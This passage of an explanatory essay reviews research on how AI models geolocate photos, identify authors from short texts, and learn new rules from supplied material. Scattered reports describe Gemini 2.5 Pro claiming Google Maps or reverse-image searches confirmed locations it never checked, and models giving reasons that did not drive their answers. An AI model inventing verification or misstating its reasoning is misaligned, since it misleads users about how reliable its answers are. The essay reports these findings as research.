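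bias intensity = log P(suggested place, given the whole photo) − log P(suggested place, given the photo with the landmark hidden)

The suggested place is the answer the model would give from the landmark alone. A positive value means the landmark makes the model more confident in that answer. A second measure shows whether the landmark also lowers the true location's probability relative to that of the suggested place.

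The researchers kept 3,000 photos that scored above a threshold on both. OpenAI's GPT-4o placed 30.5% of them within 25 kilometers. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 16.8%, compared with 27.9% on Im2GPS3k. The scores are low partly because the researchers used a larger Qwen model to select photos with misleading landmarks. The test shows that models make this error, but not how often they would make it on ordinary photos.

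Further training that rewarded the small Qwen model for using several pieces of evidence raised its score from 16.8% to 27.3%. That training used only about 30,000 images, so the model may already have known much of what it needed but given it too little weight. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten tested o3 on Tianducheng, a Chinese development that imitates Paris, o3 did not mistake it for Paris. But Tianducheng is well known for the imitation, so o3 may have learned about it in training.

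Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, found only a weak link between a tourist attraction's popularity and how accurately OpenAI's Sora 2 depicted it. They had Sora 2 make videos of 500 attractions, compared the videos with real photos, and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. The rank correlation between popularity and accuracy was 0.23 when people judged the videos, and between 0.10 and 0.25 on three automatic measures. A correlation of 0.23 means that popularity rank accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy rank.

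However, the prompts described each scene in three to six sentences, including details of the architecture, which supplied some of the knowledge the test was meant to measure, though shorter prompts lowered the scores only slightly in a trial with 50 attractions. All 500 places also came from a large public collection of landmark photos, which leaves out truly obscure places. Liu and Zhang suggest that Sora 2 may have been equally mediocre everywhere, since most scores were between 3 and 4 out of 5, and that differences between places could grow as models improve. Their result is a reason to doubt that models are always more accurate about famous places, but drawing a building correctly is a different task from recognizing where a photo was taken.

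### Writers who tested themselves

The amount of training data varies even more between authors, from columnists with millions of published words to people who have never posted anything. Piper's report in The Argument led several other writers to try Claude Opus 4.7 on their own work. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who kept shortening passages to find how little text Claude needed. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman tried three recent passages and four old essays. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, used a new description of a jiu-jitsu move.

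| Writer | Text | Words | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | Start of a political column | 125 | Yes |
| Piper | Fantasy novel | About 500 | Yes |
| McArdle | Eulogy | 124 | Yes |
| McArdle | Science fiction novel | 1,132 | Yes |
| McArdle | Romance novel | 1,441 | Yes |
| Kaufman | Introduction to a post about family gatherings | 55 | Yes |
| Kaufman | Email about fans in a dance hall | 79 | Yes |
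| Kaufman | Draft post about giving up dairy | 121 | Yes |
| Kaufman | Four college application drafts from 2003 | 332 to 602 | None of them |
| Stevens | Description of a jiu-jitsu move | About 290 | Yes |

Piper and McArdle are both known as journalists, and Claude needed several times as many words to recognize them from their fiction as from their journalism. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all failed to identify Kaufman as the author of four old drafts, though each draft was more than twice as long as any of the successfully identified passages. Kaufman thinks the style had changed too much since 2003. If so, the models had learned the later style from the blog, and the extra length couldn't make up for the difference.

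Subject matter probably helped too, since few people write to a committee about fans, dancers and musicians. When Werdmüller repeated the experiment in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Claude cited the way the essay treated the open social web as a movement.

Stevens's case is the best evidence that a model may need very little data about a person. Claude reliably named Stevens as the author of a text about jiu-jitsu, though Stevens had written almost nothing on the subject before, so the topic was little help. Stevens claims to be "one of the most minor Internet personalities" to have written anything online, and Claude said it didn't know who Stevens was.

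The prompt did include some hints. Stevens introduced the 290 words with a paragraph of more than 100 words, which mentioned that Claude had recognized the same author in other tests. That suggests someone with published work and an interest in what Claude can do, which greatly reduces the number of candidates. Claude couldn't identify Stevens from this introduction alone, so the 290 words must have contributed. But Stevens has a blog, and there was a small amount of training data.

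### Wrong guesses and famous names

When models guessed wrong about Piper's writing, they named other established writers. ChatGPT suggested Matthew Yglesias for the column, Freddie deBoer for a school report and the novelist K.J. Parker for the fantasy. Gemini suggested Scott Alexander, Duncan Sabien and Ursula Vernon for various passages. ChatGPT had also considered Yglesias and Nate Silver before it recognized Lee. As with Colorado, a sensible guesser should favor people who write a lot, so these errors are compatible with good reasoning.

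In Piper's tests on friends, Claude couldn't identify those who had published little under their own names. Given messages one of them had written in a private chat group, it named Piper and another member with an internet presence, both close friends of the author. The model had apparently recognized the writing habits of a social circle, then chosen the members whose writing was in its training data.

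A reader of Piper's article accidentally showed how easily the prior can change. Claude kept attributing Piper's text to Alexander, Yglesias and a few others. The reader then noticed that most of these names were on a list of favorite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time.

### Eighteen thousand texts

People are more likely to post about a model that recognizes them than about one that doesn't, so stories like these can't show how often models succeed. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models 18,677 texts, one at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Every text had either never been public or appeared after the models' training data ended.

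The largest group was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 49% of the time. The models can't have memorized the answers, because nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names. But reviewers usually publish papers of their own, so the models had probably read other work by many of them.

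When Fable 5.2 had to give the username of the person who wrote a Reddit comment, it was more accurate for people who had written more. It named the right user for 31% of comments overall, but for 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. It also did much better in a forum about the programming language C++ (79%) than in one about anthropology (13%). The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums.

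Since outsiders can't search the training data, Desai and colleagues had each model rate its familiarity with an author from the name alone. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% by those it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by those it rated unfamiliar. With only 91 attempts, the true rate for unfamiliar authors could still be as high as about 3%. Familiarity is only an indirect measure of the number of training documents, but such a steep decline is hard to reconcile with a general ability to deduce who wrote a text.

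Across all the kinds of text, Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of. Stevens used an earlier model and a more suggestive prompt, but success with such authors appears to be rare, and people are more likely to post about successes than failures.

The same researchers asked models to identify AI-written texts, a task where it is easier to tell what training could have covered. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including two models released after Opus 5.5. It named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It had learned the companies' styles well enough to recognize them in new models, but it could not name those models. DIG showed much the same pattern on OSV-5M, usually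 finding the right region but almost never the exact spot.

Extra reasoning improved accuracy most for people a model rated as only a little familiar. When Desai and colleagues raised Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% on those it rated very familiar. They compare this to earlier findings that thinking helps models recall rare facts. If the same thing happened here, the extra reasoning worked partly by retrieving stored knowledge that a quick answer would have missed.

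## Does longer reasoning help, and do the stated reasons produce the answer?

Extra reasoning made Claude Fable 5.2 much better at identifying Reddit users it had little stored knowledge about. Experiments with photos have found much smaller gains or, in several cases, none. If models work out locations by reasoning, more reasoning should help. And if their written reasons produce their answers, changing the evidence those reasons rely on should change the answers.

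### More effort on the same photos

EarthWhere, the benchmark that showed models doing far better on European and American images than on Chinese ones, also tested reasoning effort. It has 810 images. For 500 panoramas, a model has to pick the country from four options, and the wrong ones are usually neighboring countries. Qian and colleagues used two AI models to discard panoramas that contained giveaways such as flags or showed too little. The other 310 images are frames from YouTube and Bilibili videos, and a model has to give coordinates or a place name for each, often down to the street.

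Researchers tested o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 at several effort settings. On the country questions, raising effort from medium to high improved o3's score by 1.3% and lowered GPT-5's by 1.5% with web search and 2.5% without. Each change amounts to at most about a dozen of the 500 answers, so there is little sign that more effort helped or hurt.

Raising the reasoning effort seemed to help more on the street-level images. From low to medium effort, the average score for place names rose by a relative 14.0% on Bilibili images and 5.9% on YouTube images, but high effort brought no further gain. The Bilibili score rose only from 21.4 to 24.4 out of 100.

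All three models could search the web in that comparison. Qian and colleagues also published scores without search, and averaging those gives a different picture:

| Images | Web search | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | No | 23.8 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Bilibili | Yes | 21.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| YouTube | No | 74.6 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| YouTube | Yes | 74.2 | 74.2 | 77.7 |

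Without search, average scores fell slightly with each increase in effort. The extra thinking on Bilibili images may therefore have helped the models search rather than infer more from the picture.

The 5.9% gain on YouTube images is doubtful even with search. It depends on a score of 83.1 for GPT-5 at medium effort, but the complete results list 83.1 as its score without search and 69.9 with search. The gain disappears when 69.9 is used, as in the table above. The scores also come from only about 26 images, so one image can move a model's score by almost four points.

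Reasoning may still help models locate photos, since a model set to low effort still reasons and may already take the steps that matter. GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, offers a rough comparison. It scored 23.2 on Bilibili and 71.9 on YouTube without search, while o3 at high effort scored 23.9 and 79.7. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the prompt asked every model to write out some reasoning.

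Long reasoning can also lead a model to abandon the right answer. Given an aerial view of the Chinese port of Dalian, the open model GLM-4.5V mentioned Dalian as a possibility, then wrote that "Dalian's coastline is different" and answered Xiamen, about 1,600 kilometers to the south.

Longer thinking does help on other visual tasks. *PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on video questions that they can answer only by combining several conditions, such as who did something and when. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently became more accurate as its thinking budget rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Each step in answering such a question produces something that the next step needs, but inference from a photo of an empty road may not involve such a chain of steps.

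The useful amount of reasoning probably also depends on the photo. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded during training for reasoning longer about ambiguous scenes and less about obvious ones. In two of the paper's examples, the model used 202 tokens on an ambiguous scene and 156 on a photo of the Olympic rings.

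The three models in EarthWhere's effort experiments date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5, on street photos from 109 sites in 30 cities. Three of the models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B) had to fill in a checklist of visible evidence before answering, covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain. The study did not vary reasoning effort.

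The models filled in the checklist in over 99% of their responses, but it hardly helped. The researchers ran 2,538 comparisons at 18 sites, each using the same photo with and without the checklist. The share of answers within a kilometer did not change at hard-to-recognize sites. At easier sites it rose by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Piper's elaborate prompt didn't help o3 in Goedecke's test either. Zhang and Wang suggest that a checklist can only reorganize evidence the model has already extracted from the photo.

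### A region but not a street

In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about locations. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and about 33,000 photos from social media. Larger models had written an explanation for each photo, and the researchers kept only those where two of the models agreed on the place and gave similar reasons.

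The model, GLOBE, then learned by reinforcement. It wrote several answers for each photo, and training strengthened those that scored above the group's average. The score combined three rewards: one for judging whether the photo could be located at all, one for mentioning things that appeared in the image or the stored explanation, and one for the location itself. The location reward gave full credit for the right city, partial credit for only the right country, and none for the wrong country.

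| Training | Right city | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.2% | 78.3% |
| Imitating examples | 46.4% | 84.9% |
| Reward for the right place only | 50.3% | 87.3% |
| Rewards for the right place and for the explanation | 50.5% | 87.2% |
| All three rewards | 53.2% | 88.5% |

Training clearly helped, but rewarding better explanations as well as correct places made almost no difference until the researchers added the third reward. When they used the explanation reward alone, it raised city accuracy to 48.8%. But the stored explanations may have named the places they described, and the reward would then have taught the model some locations directly. The gain may therefore be weaker evidence that better reasons produce better answers than it first appears.

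Li and colleagues found that GLOBE's approach works less well for finding exact coordinates. It relies on general clues such as language, architecture and vegetation, which nearby places share. Mediterranean buildings, European Union flags and signs in English fit many European cities. They concluded that even accurate reasoning from such clues can narrow the location to a region but not to an exact spot.

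The likelihood ratio between two streets in the same town is close to 1 for all of these clues, so a model can combine them perfectly and still have little basis for choosing between the streets. It needs a clue that differs between them, such as a shop name, and stored information about where that shop is.

In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GLOBE on 2,500 recent street-level photos from Chinese cities. GLOBE placed about 60% of them within 750 kilometers but only two within 500 meters. The test was somewhat unfair to GLOBE, which had learned to name cities rather than give coordinates. Still, Li and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern.

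### Looking it up

Some of what people call reasoning in these models is looking things up. If a model reads a shop sign, searches for the shop and copies its address, it hasn't inferred the address from the photo, and it didn't need to have the address stored either.

In EarthWhere, web search lowered accuracy on the country questions by 1.7% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. The panoramas used for those questions contained little to search for. On the street-level images, search raised the average score for place names from 21.4 to 22.8 on Bilibili and from 72.2 to 76.9 on YouTube.

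Search made the biggest difference where the answer had to be exact. On YouTube images whose answer was a set of coordinates, it raised the share that o4-mini placed within a kilometer from 27.1% to 52.7%, but the share within 200 kilometers only from 68.8% to 71.0%. It didn't help o3, whose share within a kilometer hardly changed and whose share within 200 kilometers fell from 84.2% to 74.0%. Some of the successes may have come from looking up the answer, because Qian and colleagues took the images from public videos that reveal the location at the end.

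Ji and colleagues gave a model maps. Their system can search for a business or landmark by name, read its details, view street maps and satellite images, and zoom in on the photo. It proposes a place, looks it up, compares the result with the photo and tries again. To see which tools mattered, they gave each type separately to the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, before any special training:

| Tool | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
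|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| Zoom | 1.5% | 26.5% | 53.6% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 29.3% | 49.7% |
| Maps | 16.2% | 28.1% | 44.6% |

Using maps made the model about fourteen times as likely to guess within 500 meters, a gain that no amount of reasoning about architecture had achieved. It also made the model more likely to guess the wrong part of the country, which Ji and colleagues attribute to misleading search results. For example, a shop name may match branches in several cities, and relying on the first match can lead the model to drop a good guess about the region.

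Reinforcement learning largely fixed this. After training with the tools, the model placed 19.3% of the photos within 500 meters and 72.6% within 750 kilometers, so it had learned to use maps without losing what it could already tell from the photo. Gemini 3 Pro, which had access to Google's search and maps, placed 8.0% within 500 meters.

The researchers also had the trained model make four attempts at each photo and a second model read them and choose one. This raised the share of guesses within 500 meters to 22.1%. The extra computation helped, but each attempt also added more lookups. The second model could compare the attempts against real map results, which are easier to check than a model's opinion that a hillside looks Portuguese.

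### Comparing models' reasons with champions' reasons

A model can find the right place and still give poor reasons for it. The GeoRC benchmark measures how closely models' reasons match those of three GeoGuessr champions, who wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

Talreja and colleagues score an explanation by breaking it into separate points. A language model rates from 0 to 100 how well each point matches the expert's explanation as a whole, and the average is the precision. It then does the reverse, rating how well each of the expert's points matches the model's explanation, and that average is the recall. The final score combines the two:

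F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Listing everything in the photo might raise recall but would lower precision, because experts mention only details that help distinguish one place from another. If an explanation had a precision of 30 and a recall of 60, its F1 would be 40, below the simple average of 45.

The researchers compared the automatic ratings with grades the players gave. The correlation was 0.69, and individual scores typically differed by about 12 points, so the method is better for comparing averages than for judging a single explanation.

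| Source of the explanation | Average F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 56.7 | 90% to 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Invented without the photo | 18.1 | – |
| An expert's explanation of a different photo | 1.9 | – |

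A language model wrote the invented explanations from the correct country and city, without seeing the photo. It scored 18.1 by listing features typical of the place. The experts' explanations averaged only 56.7 when compared with one another, since two people can identify the same road from different details. GPT-4.1's score was about two-thirds of the way from the invented explanations' score to the experts'.

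Better explanations did not always come with more accurate guesses. Among the five commercial models, GPT-4.1 had the best explanations and the lowest accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country for 64.4% of the photos, yet its explanations were hardly closer to the experts' than the invented ones were. We would expect this from a model that guesses the country directly from the look of a scene and comes up with reasons afterward. Similarly, ChatGPT recognized Lee's writing but could not explain how.

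Talreja and colleagues found other signs of this in the low-scoring explanations. The models often stated a conclusion and then justified it, whereas the players considered several countries and ruled them out one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post as proof that a photo was taken in Germany, when it was taken in Czechia. For another photo, it correctly named Ukraine but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village, although it had no access to Google Maps.

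EarthWhere reports a similar invention by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did have web search. The model placed a 1950s beach photo in Ostend, Belgium, and wrote that reverse image searches confirmed the photo was widely identified as Ostend. The beach was on the south coast of England, about 250 kilometers away.

The models also missed small details that the players used, such as yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama. Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such details when they shrink an image before processing it. This could help explain why reasoning effort had a weak effect, since more reasoning can't recover a detail the model never received. The models' scores generally rose when Qian and colleagues included in the prompt clues that people had found in the images.

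EarthWhere also scores a model's written reasoning by how many of those clues it uses, giving more weight to the most informative ones. These reasoning scores correlated only weakly with answer scores. The correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 depending on the model, so reasoning scores accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in answer scores. When GPT-5 went from low to high effort on Bilibili images without search, it used more of the clues, but its average answer score fell from 26.1 to 23.6.

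Some of this has innocent explanations. The champions sometimes used a compass, which the models did not have, and also knew which Street View car covered which country. A model could rely on different but equally good evidence and still get a low score. GPT-5 also shows only a summary of its reasoning, so it may use clues that the summary leaves out.

### Changing the clues

Even if a model's stated reasons matched an expert's perfectly, that would not show what caused its answer. A model could recognize a Spanish road at a glance and then list the same signposts a champion would. o3's shadow calculations raised the same doubt. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer, and they can test this by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the answer changes.

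In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with photos. In one example, a model said a shopping street was in Columbus, Ohio, and cited the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci stores as its main evidence. The researchers erased the Tiffany storefront, and the model still answered Columbus. When they instead added a plaque reading "Plaza Marie Jose Marti", the model changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida.

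The model evidently didn't need the storefront, its main stated clue, so its explanation exaggerated how much the answer depended on it. That alone doesn't make the explanation false, because a careful detective with five good clues would also keep the same suspect after losing one. The plaque shows that text in the image can change the answer, at least when it points strongly to somewhere else.

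Xu and colleagues developed this into a way of protecting people's privacy. First, o3 lists the clues in a photo, and a formula chooses one to edit:

score = 0.8 × (1 − share of the image that the clue covers) + 0.2 × relevance

Relevance is o3's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the clue helps to locate the photo. The formula strongly favors small clues. A clue that covers 2% of the image and has a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.88, while one that covers 20% and has a relevance of 1 scores 0.84. An image editor then makes three versions of the photo by removing the clue, replacing it or adding something misleading. The system keeps the version that moves o3's guess the farthest.

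The edited photos also misled models that were not used to choose them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 32.2% to 9.5% in naming the city and from 98.8% to 83.4% in naming the country. Random noise across the whole image left its city accuracy almost unchanged, at 30.6%, so disturbing the picture does not by itself explain the drop.

These results show that small, visible details can determine which city a model names. They are weaker evidence of whether models rely on the reasons they give, because the formula often skips the clue that o3 rated highest. The system also picks the most disruptive of three edits, some of which add false evidence.

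Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *GeoCloak*, found that the decisive clue is often one that people would overlook. In their main example, a small sign on the floor in Khmer script shows that the photo is from Cambodia. Their system suppresses such clues and adds specially designed pixel noise, which together cut five models' average accuracy at naming the city from 41.2% to 9.9%. That drop doesn't show how much the clues alone contributed, although Wu and colleagues report that editing the clues gave strong protection by itself.

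The method also worked against GeoCLIP, an older system that matches photos to coordinates without writing reasons. PlaNet also changed its answer when researchers covered part of a photo. So if an answer depends on a particular sign or tree, the system is responding to that object, but it may not have reasoned about it in words.

Zhang and Wang changed the text instead of the photo, telling models "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place up to 6 kilometers from the true spot. The hint was honest but vague. At the 65 sites that models found hard to recognize, with hints up to 3 kilometers away, the typical answer was as far from the true spot as the hint was. We would see this if models were repeating the hint, but they named the hinted place in fewer than a third of their answers at those sites.

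Even when models filled in the checklist with observations about architecture and vegetation, their typical error at hard sites still matched the distance to the hint almost exactly for hints up to 3 kilometers away. The observations may have been accurate, but they can't have had much effect on the answer. Anyone reading the completed checklist could easily have concluded that the model had used them to locate the photo.

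Models do use the photo, though. In a second test, Zhang and Wang asked models whether a photo was taken within 150 meters of a named place. The models wrongly said yes to 37.7% of false claims with the real photo, but to only 5.0% when the researchers replaced it with a street scene from another continent. With a plain gray image, they never said yes. Warning models that the user's hint might be wrong also raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points at easily recognized sites, but not at hard ones, where models had little evidence besides the hint.

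Researchers could test written reasoning more directly by editing it. For example, they could let a model write that cars in the photo drive on the left, change "left" to "right", and have the model continue from there. If the model still names a country where people drive on the left, that sentence did not affect its answer. Outsiders can run this test on open models, but not on a model like GPT-5, whose developer shows only a summary of its reasoning.

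## Can models learn patterns that training did not contain?

Tests with photos and paragraphs always leave some doubt, because outsiders can't see everything a model learned in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a rule after training ends and giving it to the model with the question. The rule can't have been in the training data, so a model that answers correctly must have learned it from the supplied material. Researchers call this context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it can use the rule only while it has the material or its own notes on it.

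As a control, researchers can ask the same question without the material. If the model then fails, its earlier success depended on the material. The model still uses much of what it learned in training, such as how to read a manual or follow an argument, but the rule is new to it.

### Invented laws

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 500 sets of material that experts had prepared, which were meant to contain information the models had not learned in training. Some describe the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language that doesn't exist. Others change real facts, or come from specialized or very recent sources that training data barely covers.

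Each set comes with up to 12 tasks, such as deciding a court case under the invented laws. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With it, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

Strict grading explains part of these low scores. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer fails if it misses any of them. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would pass about a quarter of the tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25).

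In one task, a user wants a drone to carry hazardous cargo in gusting wind and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. The supplied manual lists no such function. Gemini 3 Pro had learned enough of the manual to identify this and refuse, but its answer still failed because its alternative plan left out the manual's mandatory request for airspace.

Scores also depend on which model grades the answers, so 23.7% is not the share of new rules that GPT-5.1 can learn. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader, and two other models agreed with more than 90% of its judgments. But when *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the grader, five models given the full material scored between 1.7% and 6.6%. The paper suggests that GPT-5.4 may have applied the criteria more strictly.

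Much of CL-bench tests careful reading more than discovery. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) split the tasks' demands into about 17,500 items and traced 71.6% of them to explicit statements in the task or its material. A model had to infer only 2.8% from examples or repeated conventions.

One category comes closer to scientific discovery because it asks models to find patterns in data or to reason inside a simulated environment. The ten models averaged about 12% there, about six points lower than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that finding laws in experimental data remains a fundamental challenge, but GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, more than its average for the whole benchmark. It did worse on observational records (16.8%), and most models scored below 11% on simulations. Some of the experimental tasks may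 also be less new than they look. One uses data on electrons spiraling in a magnetic field, and training already covers the physics involved.

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing, or got worse, on several kinds of task.

### Rules taught in pictures

*MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison with geolocation. It taught models rules through images, illustrated manuals and videos, and in each of 102 tasks a model had to apply what it learned to a new image. For example, a model might have to classify leaves after studying labeled pictures, or work out how far motion travels along a chain of gears when one is broken.

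GPT-5.4 solved 14.7% of the tasks without thinking and 26.5% with thinking, a difference of 12 tasks. The higher score was the best in the main comparison. GPT-5.4 reached 31.4% when it worked as an agent, which let it recheck the images, but working as an agent did not improve Claude Opus 4.6's score.

Thinking helped most on tasks where the model had to infer an unstated rule from examples. GPT-5.4's score on these tasks rose from 4.8% to 23.8%. The percentages imply that there were 21 tasks, and that the number solved rose from one to five. This is a small sample, but the gain contrasts with the photo tests, where more effort barely helped models identify locations. The difference makes sense if quick answers depend on associations learned in training, because a model would have learned none for a newly invented rule.

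Chen and colleagues also changed what GPT-5.4 received, using 24 tasks that they could put into words:

| What GPT-5.4 received, with thinking on | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The original teaching material and test image | 37.5% |
| The test image without the teaching material | 0.0% |
| The original, plus a description of the test image | 62.5% |
| Everything as text | 75.0% |

The score was zero partly because the researchers revised or dropped invented tasks that a model could solve without the teaching material. The rise to 75% is more informative. GPT-5.4 solved twice as many tasks when it no longer had to read the pictures, so many of its failures came from misreading them rather than from an inability to learn the rule. However, the researchers also tidied the material when they turned it into text, which may have made the rules easier to find.

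Models sometimes failed because they applied a rule from training instead of a conflicting rule they had been given, much as GPT-3.5 had answered Istanbul when its examples pointed to Ankara. Neither benchmark has human scores, so we don't know how people would do on these tasks.

### Games without instructions

The models in those two studies date from early 2026 or before, and later models have improved quickly on a related test, ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

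In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. The news site The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the model could remember.

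ARC Prize's standard software carries forward only the notes a model writes from one step to the next. The alternative also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes let the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

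| Astra's reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra could keep only its notes, it generally scored higher with more reasoning effort, although it did worse at low effort than with none. When it could keep its reasoning, the effort setting made little difference. Astra seems to have been able to work out the games in both cases, but to have lost much of what it had worked out when it kept only its notes.

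Astra's notes are good evidence of learning. In one game, it invented a shorthand for colored mechanisms that change length, and planned its moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The human players were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

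Recall can't easily explain this, since ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores. But it does publish practice games, and developers could have trained models on many puzzles like them. Training would then have taught Astra a method for finding the rules of such games, though it would still have had to discover the rules of each new one.

The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that much of the real world does not. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model builds symbolic models of unfamiliar worlds, which he has long argued AI needs. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the test with its reasoning preserved, so scores on it are no longer very informative.

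### Getting better with practice

Lee argued that models pick up few new patterns after training. The first results from *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by the research organization Epoch AI, supported him. Models played an obscure board game ten times in a row, with the rulebook and a place to keep notes. The score, out of 21 objectives, came from the better of the last two games.

A strong model might score well without learning from practice, so Epoch AI also ran each model with only two games, both of which counted, and subtracted that score from the ten-game score. In July 2026, the differences were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three.

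An outside audit had criticized the models for leaving contradictions in their notes uncorrected and for recording anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI agreed that its setup might understate what models can learn, but declined to make them reorganize their notes because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. It also found that the models improved little more over 18 games than over 10, though people can need dozens to master the game.

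GPT-6 Astra found a way to use one card to bypass much of the game's planning. The best human player in Epoch AI's trial had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card, on the grounds that it wanted to measure broad learning and not whether a model could find one shortcut. The shortcut was still a discovery, and earlier models had used the card without finding it.

Models also improved in other tests from October 2026, by amounts that depended on the software around them. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which puts agents in unfamiliar environments, Claude Opus 5's best score ranged from 50.7 to 81.8 depending on the agent system. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the same model completed 42.2% of the work in a first trial and 47.7% in a second, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 went from 27.0% to 40.2%. Both models used more tokens in the second trial, so some of the gain may come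 from extra work rather than learning.

These results weaken Lee's general claim. They don't settle his narrower point about hunches that a model can't put into words, because an agent in these tests retains much of what it learns by writing it down. Recognizing an author's style is a better test of that point, since readers can often do it without being able to explain how.

### Learning a stranger's style

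Claude recognizes well-known columnists because their work was in its training data. To identify a writer whose work was not, it would need samples of their writing along with the question. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with three small open models and blog posts from 2004. "Zero-shot" means that the models got no training for the task and no worked examples.

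| What the model received | Candidates | Chance level | Texts to identify | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a label for each author | 3 | 33.3% | 30 | 43.3% |
| Only a label for each author | 10 | 10% | 100 | 12.0% |
| One writing sample from each author | 10 | 10% | 30 | 43.3% |
| A description of each author's style | 10 | 10% | 30 | 33.3% |

The two 43.3% results mean very different things. In the first row, Google's Gemma had to choose among three anonymous labels that gave no information about how anyone wrote. It got 13 of 30 texts right. Guessing would get 10 right on average, and would get at least 13 about one time in six.

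Alibaba's Qwen also got 13 out of 30 with the writing samples, but it had ten authors to choose from, so guessing would have given only about three. That is strong evidence that Qwen used the samples. With only 30 texts, though, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%.

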